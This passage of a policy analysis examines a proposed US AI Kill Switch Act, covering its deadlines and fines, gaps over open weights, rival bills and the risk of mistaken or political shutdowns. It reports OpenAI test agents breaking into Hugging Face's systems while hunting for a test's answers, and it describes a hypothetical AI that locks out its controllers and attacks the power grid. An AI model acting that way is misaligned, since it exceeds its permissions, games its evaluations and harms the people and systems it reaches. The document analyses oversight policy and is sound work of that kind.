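| 20 March, 9 a.m. | Last moment for the developer to petition the Secretary to reconsider |
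| 25 March, 9 a.m. | The Secretary's answer to a last-minute petition is due; silence counts as refusal |
| 17 May | Last day for the developer to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order |

The petition does not suspend the order, so the model could stay off for a week before anyone has to reconsider, and the official who gave the order is the one who reviews it. The D.C. Circuit might pause the order sooner, but a full ruling would probably take months. The court did not rule on the Pentagon's March designation of Anthropic until 25 September.

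A developer that ignored the order until 25 March could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, or $140 million for the seven days. Other violations, such as lacking a working shutdown mechanism or reporting late, carry fines of up to $2 million a day. A company that earns $500 million a year from a model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine is nearly fifteen times its daily revenue. The company would get a hearing before being fined, and small violations that it corrects within 30 days would not count.

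The order in this example is probably too broad. Suspending the electricity company's account, or all agents with access to power equipment, would deal with the danger and leave the shop's agent running. But the shop could not make that argument to the Secretary, because only the company that received the order may petition. The shop would be notified if practicable, and the bill provides no compensation for its losses. The bill also sets no end date for an order and no test for when the model may return to service.

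The reporting deadline and the EU's 15 working days for correcting a system both seem too long for software that acts every few minutes. The Secretary could act earlier on a tip from the electricity company, but the bill requires that company to report only if it meets the revenue test itself.

### Whether the bill would reach the incidents behind it

The bill's sponsors cite two recent incidents in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. One is the intrusion at Hugging Face, and the other is the June withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. The sponsors promise that the bill addresses the problems both incidents caused, but its text might not cover either one.

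The bill's exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing" could keep the emergency power from covering an event like the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents started in an internal test and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the test's answers. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the power. The red-teaming exclusion might not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and Hugging Face's live systems were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would still have a good defence.

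OpenAI had also not released one of the models involved, so it had earned no revenue from offering that model to customers. For that reason alone, the bill might not cover the model.

An order would have come too late to stop the attack, which had ended five days before OpenAI's employees began to suspect their own agents. A report would have been due by 2 August. The Secretary could still have ordered OpenAI to preserve the evidence and lock the model away, which would have been useful if OpenAI had not locked the model away itself.

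The exclusion sensibly protects safety researchers, who deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown and would do so less if every success counted as a federal incident. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it once a system under test reaches a computer the tester does not control. This would cover the Hugging Face intrusion without discouraging ordinary laboratory work.

The Anthropic case raises a different problem, because the sponsors' release describes what Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were able to do but mentions no harm they had done. The draft requires the Secretary to determine that a covered incident "has occurred", and a dangerous ability is not on the list of covered incidents. To stop a model before such an incident, the government would still need export controls or some other power. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes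 the authority more broadly, as applying to models that the government "deems too dangerous".

### Models whose weights others run

An order to a developer cannot stop copies of an open model that others have downloaded, and the bill has no separate rule for those copies. Read literally, the duty to be able to stop inference might cover them, and then no developer of an open model could comply. The department must consider how developers release their weights when it updates the definitions, so it could exempt open models, but it could also write a rule so demanding that American companies stop publishing them.

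Rep. Ted Lieu seems to have had closed-weight models mainly in mind. In an interview reported in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said the bill was urgent because of unauthorised hacks by "advanced closed-weight models".

A cloud company that runs an open model for customers could itself be a covered company, but only if that model brings in $500 million a year. If the shop's agent used a Chinese open model on a small American host, the Secretary would have no one to give an order to, because the host would be below the threshold, the developer would be outside the United States, and the shop would be an ordinary customer. The bill also exempts anyone who runs a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, which could include the hobbyist behind an agent like MJ Rathbun.

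In Feldgoise and colleagues' terms, the bill therefore relies on one type of intervention owner, the large company that serves the model. This is a reasonable place to start, because these companies have the most capable systems and can cut off thousands of agents at once, even if some operators then switch to another model.

### Rival bills and California's veto

At the end of November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, and Broadband Breakfast reports that he wants to pass the bill in the "lame duck" session, the weeks before the new Congress meets in January. If it has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

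Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January. President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if they won (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He may be less likely to veto these bills than others, because Republicans have sponsored several of them.

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to install a way for humans to shut their systems down. He asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, supports the objection and reports that Paul cited the risks of the bill and the need to understand AI regulation better. There was no recorded vote, although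 headlines reported that the Senate had blocked a kill switch. Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a bill of the same name in the House eight days later.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much stronger measure. His office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a new agency that would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. Such destruction would be termination in the strictest sense, since nobody could later restore the system from stored weights. Companies that tried to evade the ban could face a "corporate death penalty".

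The Stop Rogue AI Act deals with more ordinary agents. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it on 15 September (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*). Under the bill, NIST would develop standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, and letting people grant and revoke their access. These standards would help the paper supplier with an inbox full of emails more than any emergency order could, because the supplier's difficulty is finding the agent's owner.

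| Bill | Sponsors | Main measure | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | The largest companies must be able to stop their systems; the Secretary of Homeland Security can order them to | In committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy; Kean in the House | Developers must install a shutdown mechanism | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September; introduced in the House on 24 September |
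| Stop Rogue AI Act | Lawler and Gottheimer | NIST develops standards for identifying, monitoring and controlling agents | Introduced on 15 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders | A new agency enforces a ban and supervises destruction | No timetable for a vote in mid-September |

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect these Senate bills or a safety bill from Josh Hawley to move soon.

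California came close to enacting a shutdown law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training a large model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down fully. The duty applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and covered only the copies that the developer controlled, so the bill dealt with open weights more clearly than Lieu's bill does. Cloud companies would also have needed the ability to shut down the computers these developers used.

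Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. The first criticism also applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which has the same $100 million threshold. The second applies only in part, because the act would require officials to consider the nature of an incident and the danger to critical infrastructure. Newsom returned to the question in 2026 with executive order N-9-26, which led to a 16 November deadline for recommendations. The UK government refused in September to adopt a kill switch.

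Congress may also limit how states regulate AI. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would preserve stricter state laws. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum. California could then require, for example, an incident report within 24 hours even if federal law allowed 15 days.

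### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls can treat access by a foreign national as an export even when nothing crosses a border. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

An American shop that used Fable 5 therefore lost it for 19 days, although the order did not apply to the shop's owner. The owner could place orders by hand or move the agent to another model, but moving it safely would require testing. If a test restart takes two minutes, the 150 restarts needed to catch a rare fault with reasonable confidence would take five hours. A shop could do that in a day, but a bank that has to test hundreds of procedures might still be testing when Fable 5 came back.

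Large companies do not always know when a supplier has turned on AI features in its software, according to TechTarget. They may therefore depend on a model without knowing it, and an order against a developer they have never dealt with could disable a tool they use every day. McEachran advises organisations to prepare for a shutdown. For the shop, this means testing a second model and making sure that somebody still knows how to order paper without the agent.

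The withdrawal was part of a wider policy. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* nonetheless calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

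Anthropic had few ways to challenge the June order quickly. The Commerce Department's export controls rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers, but a judge would not ordinarily consider whether the decision was reasonable. The shop's position would have been even weaker, because it was an American customer of a company that had chosen how to comply.

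Lieu complains in his release that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". This had practical effects, because a rule about nationality was poorly suited to a concern about hacking. If there had been a covered incident, an order under his bill could have required Anthropic to disable the models' hacking abilities or suspend accounts that used them. Anthropic could have petitioned by 14 June, and by 19 June it would have had either an answer or a refusal by default. It could then have gone to the D.C. Circuit 11 days before Commerce's actual controls ended.

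The bill compares favourably only if it replaces the older power. As drafted, it does not amend export law, so an administration could choose whichever route had fewer checks. The Pentagon's use of two procurement laws against Anthropic, one of which survived in court, illustrates this risk.

### Arguments about a public off switch

The case for giving governments the power to stop AI systems is that a developer acting in its own interest may wait too long, even if its staff are honest and careful. When a developer shuts down a popular model, it loses revenue and angers its customers, while much of the harm from leaving the model running falls on others, such as the companies its agents break into. Governments have the power to ground aircraft and recall food for the same reason.

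Federal law also doesn't require the largest developers to have a working shutdown switch, as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, notes in Lieu's release. A duty to maintain the switch is easier to defend than a power to order its use, because it burdens companies little in normal operation and leaves the decision to them. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option for four autonomous products, which suggests that companies do not always build one unprompted, although the bill's thresholds would exclude many agent makers.

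Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues in the same release that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." He reasons that customers will trust agents with more valuable work if somebody can stop them. This is plausible when the customer or developer controls the brake. If a government official controls it, a hospital may be less willing to depend on a model, because it would have to plan for an order that has nothing to do with its own agent.

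The release also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Few people are likely to oppose one in the abstract, and the poll does not show whether voters would want this Secretary, or the next one, to decide when to use it.

Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature. According to Giella, he told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet take over computers by themselves and resist being switched off, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. The July intrusion undermines the first part of that claim, since OpenAI's agents did take over computers that belonged to others. But Hugging Face was able to stop them there, and the main delay was in finding out whose agents they were, which monitoring would have helped with but an off switch alone would not. Monitoring and an off switch work best together, because monitoring is of little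 use if nobody can act on what it detects.

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* describes a hypothetical AI that changes the passwords on its own servers, locks out its controllers and attacks the power grid. Legally requiring a switch does not guarantee that it will work against such a system, which is a reason to put the controls outside the model's reach and test them. The bill's requirement of a "technical capability" is too vague to ensure either. A switch also creates a security risk, because anyone who stole the means of shutting down a widely used model could disrupt thousands of businesses. The department would have to address both problems in its rules.

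### A mistaken or political shutdown

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that most kill-switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who decides, what the decision shuts off and when it is justified. Lieu's bill names who decides but defines scope and justification less well, since an order "may include" anything up to a full shutdown and the grounds include any pursuit of an unintended goal.

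A mistaken shutdown could be expensive. Suppose 200,000 small businesses use a model and each loses $100 a day without it. If the Secretary shuts it down for seven days because of a false alarm, the businesses lose $140 million in total. This is more than the $100 million in damage caused by an AI system that the bill treats as a covered incident. Mistakenly suspending 20 suspicious accounts for the same week instead would cost their owners $14,000 in total, at the same daily loss.

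Deliberate misuse is the more serious worry. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism when it designated the company a supply-chain risk. An official with the same motive could easily find a pretext in the AI Kill Switch Act, because large models pursue unintended goals fairly often in small ways. Even if the power is never used, a developer that expects to need the Secretary's goodwill may hesitate to refuse a government contract or criticise a policy.

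The power to suspend individual accounts could be misused too. Developers must be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the law or the developer's terms of service. The emergency section can require them to do so only after a covered incident, but the rules might allow such orders in other cases. A newspaper or campaign group that depended on an AI agent would have good reason to worry that an official could name its account for suspension.

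The draft's safeguards require the Secretary to consult two other senior officials, keep the order proportionate, and report to Congress on the incident and the action taken. The D.C. Circuit can also review the order. But the Secretary does not need the other officials' agreement, all three serve the same president, and the report has no fixed deadline. Nonpublic information that the company submits is exempt from freedom of information requests, so outsiders might never see the evidence.

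A few amendments would make misuse harder without slowing the response to a real emergency. An order could take effect at once but lapse after seven days unless a court extended it. The amendments could require the Secretary to explain in writing why suspending particular accounts or disabling one capability would not be enough. Operators could have the right to petition too, since they bear much of the harm from a suspension and may know that a narrower measure would work. The department could publish each order within days, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

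After seven days, a court would only have to decide whether the government had enough evidence to keep a powerful model off for another week. Judges already make similar decisions when they extend temporary restraining orders. They would not have to determine why the model had escaped its developer's control. Seven days might be too short for that, and judges are not experts on the subject.

Congress would also need to decide who is accountable for a mistaken order. US law generally protects the federal government from damages claims over decisions that involve judgement and policy, so the 200,000 businesses would probably recover nothing. The same protection would make it hard for victims to sue if the Secretary received a clear report and did nothing. A government-funded compensation fund for operators would give officials a reason to choose the narrower order.
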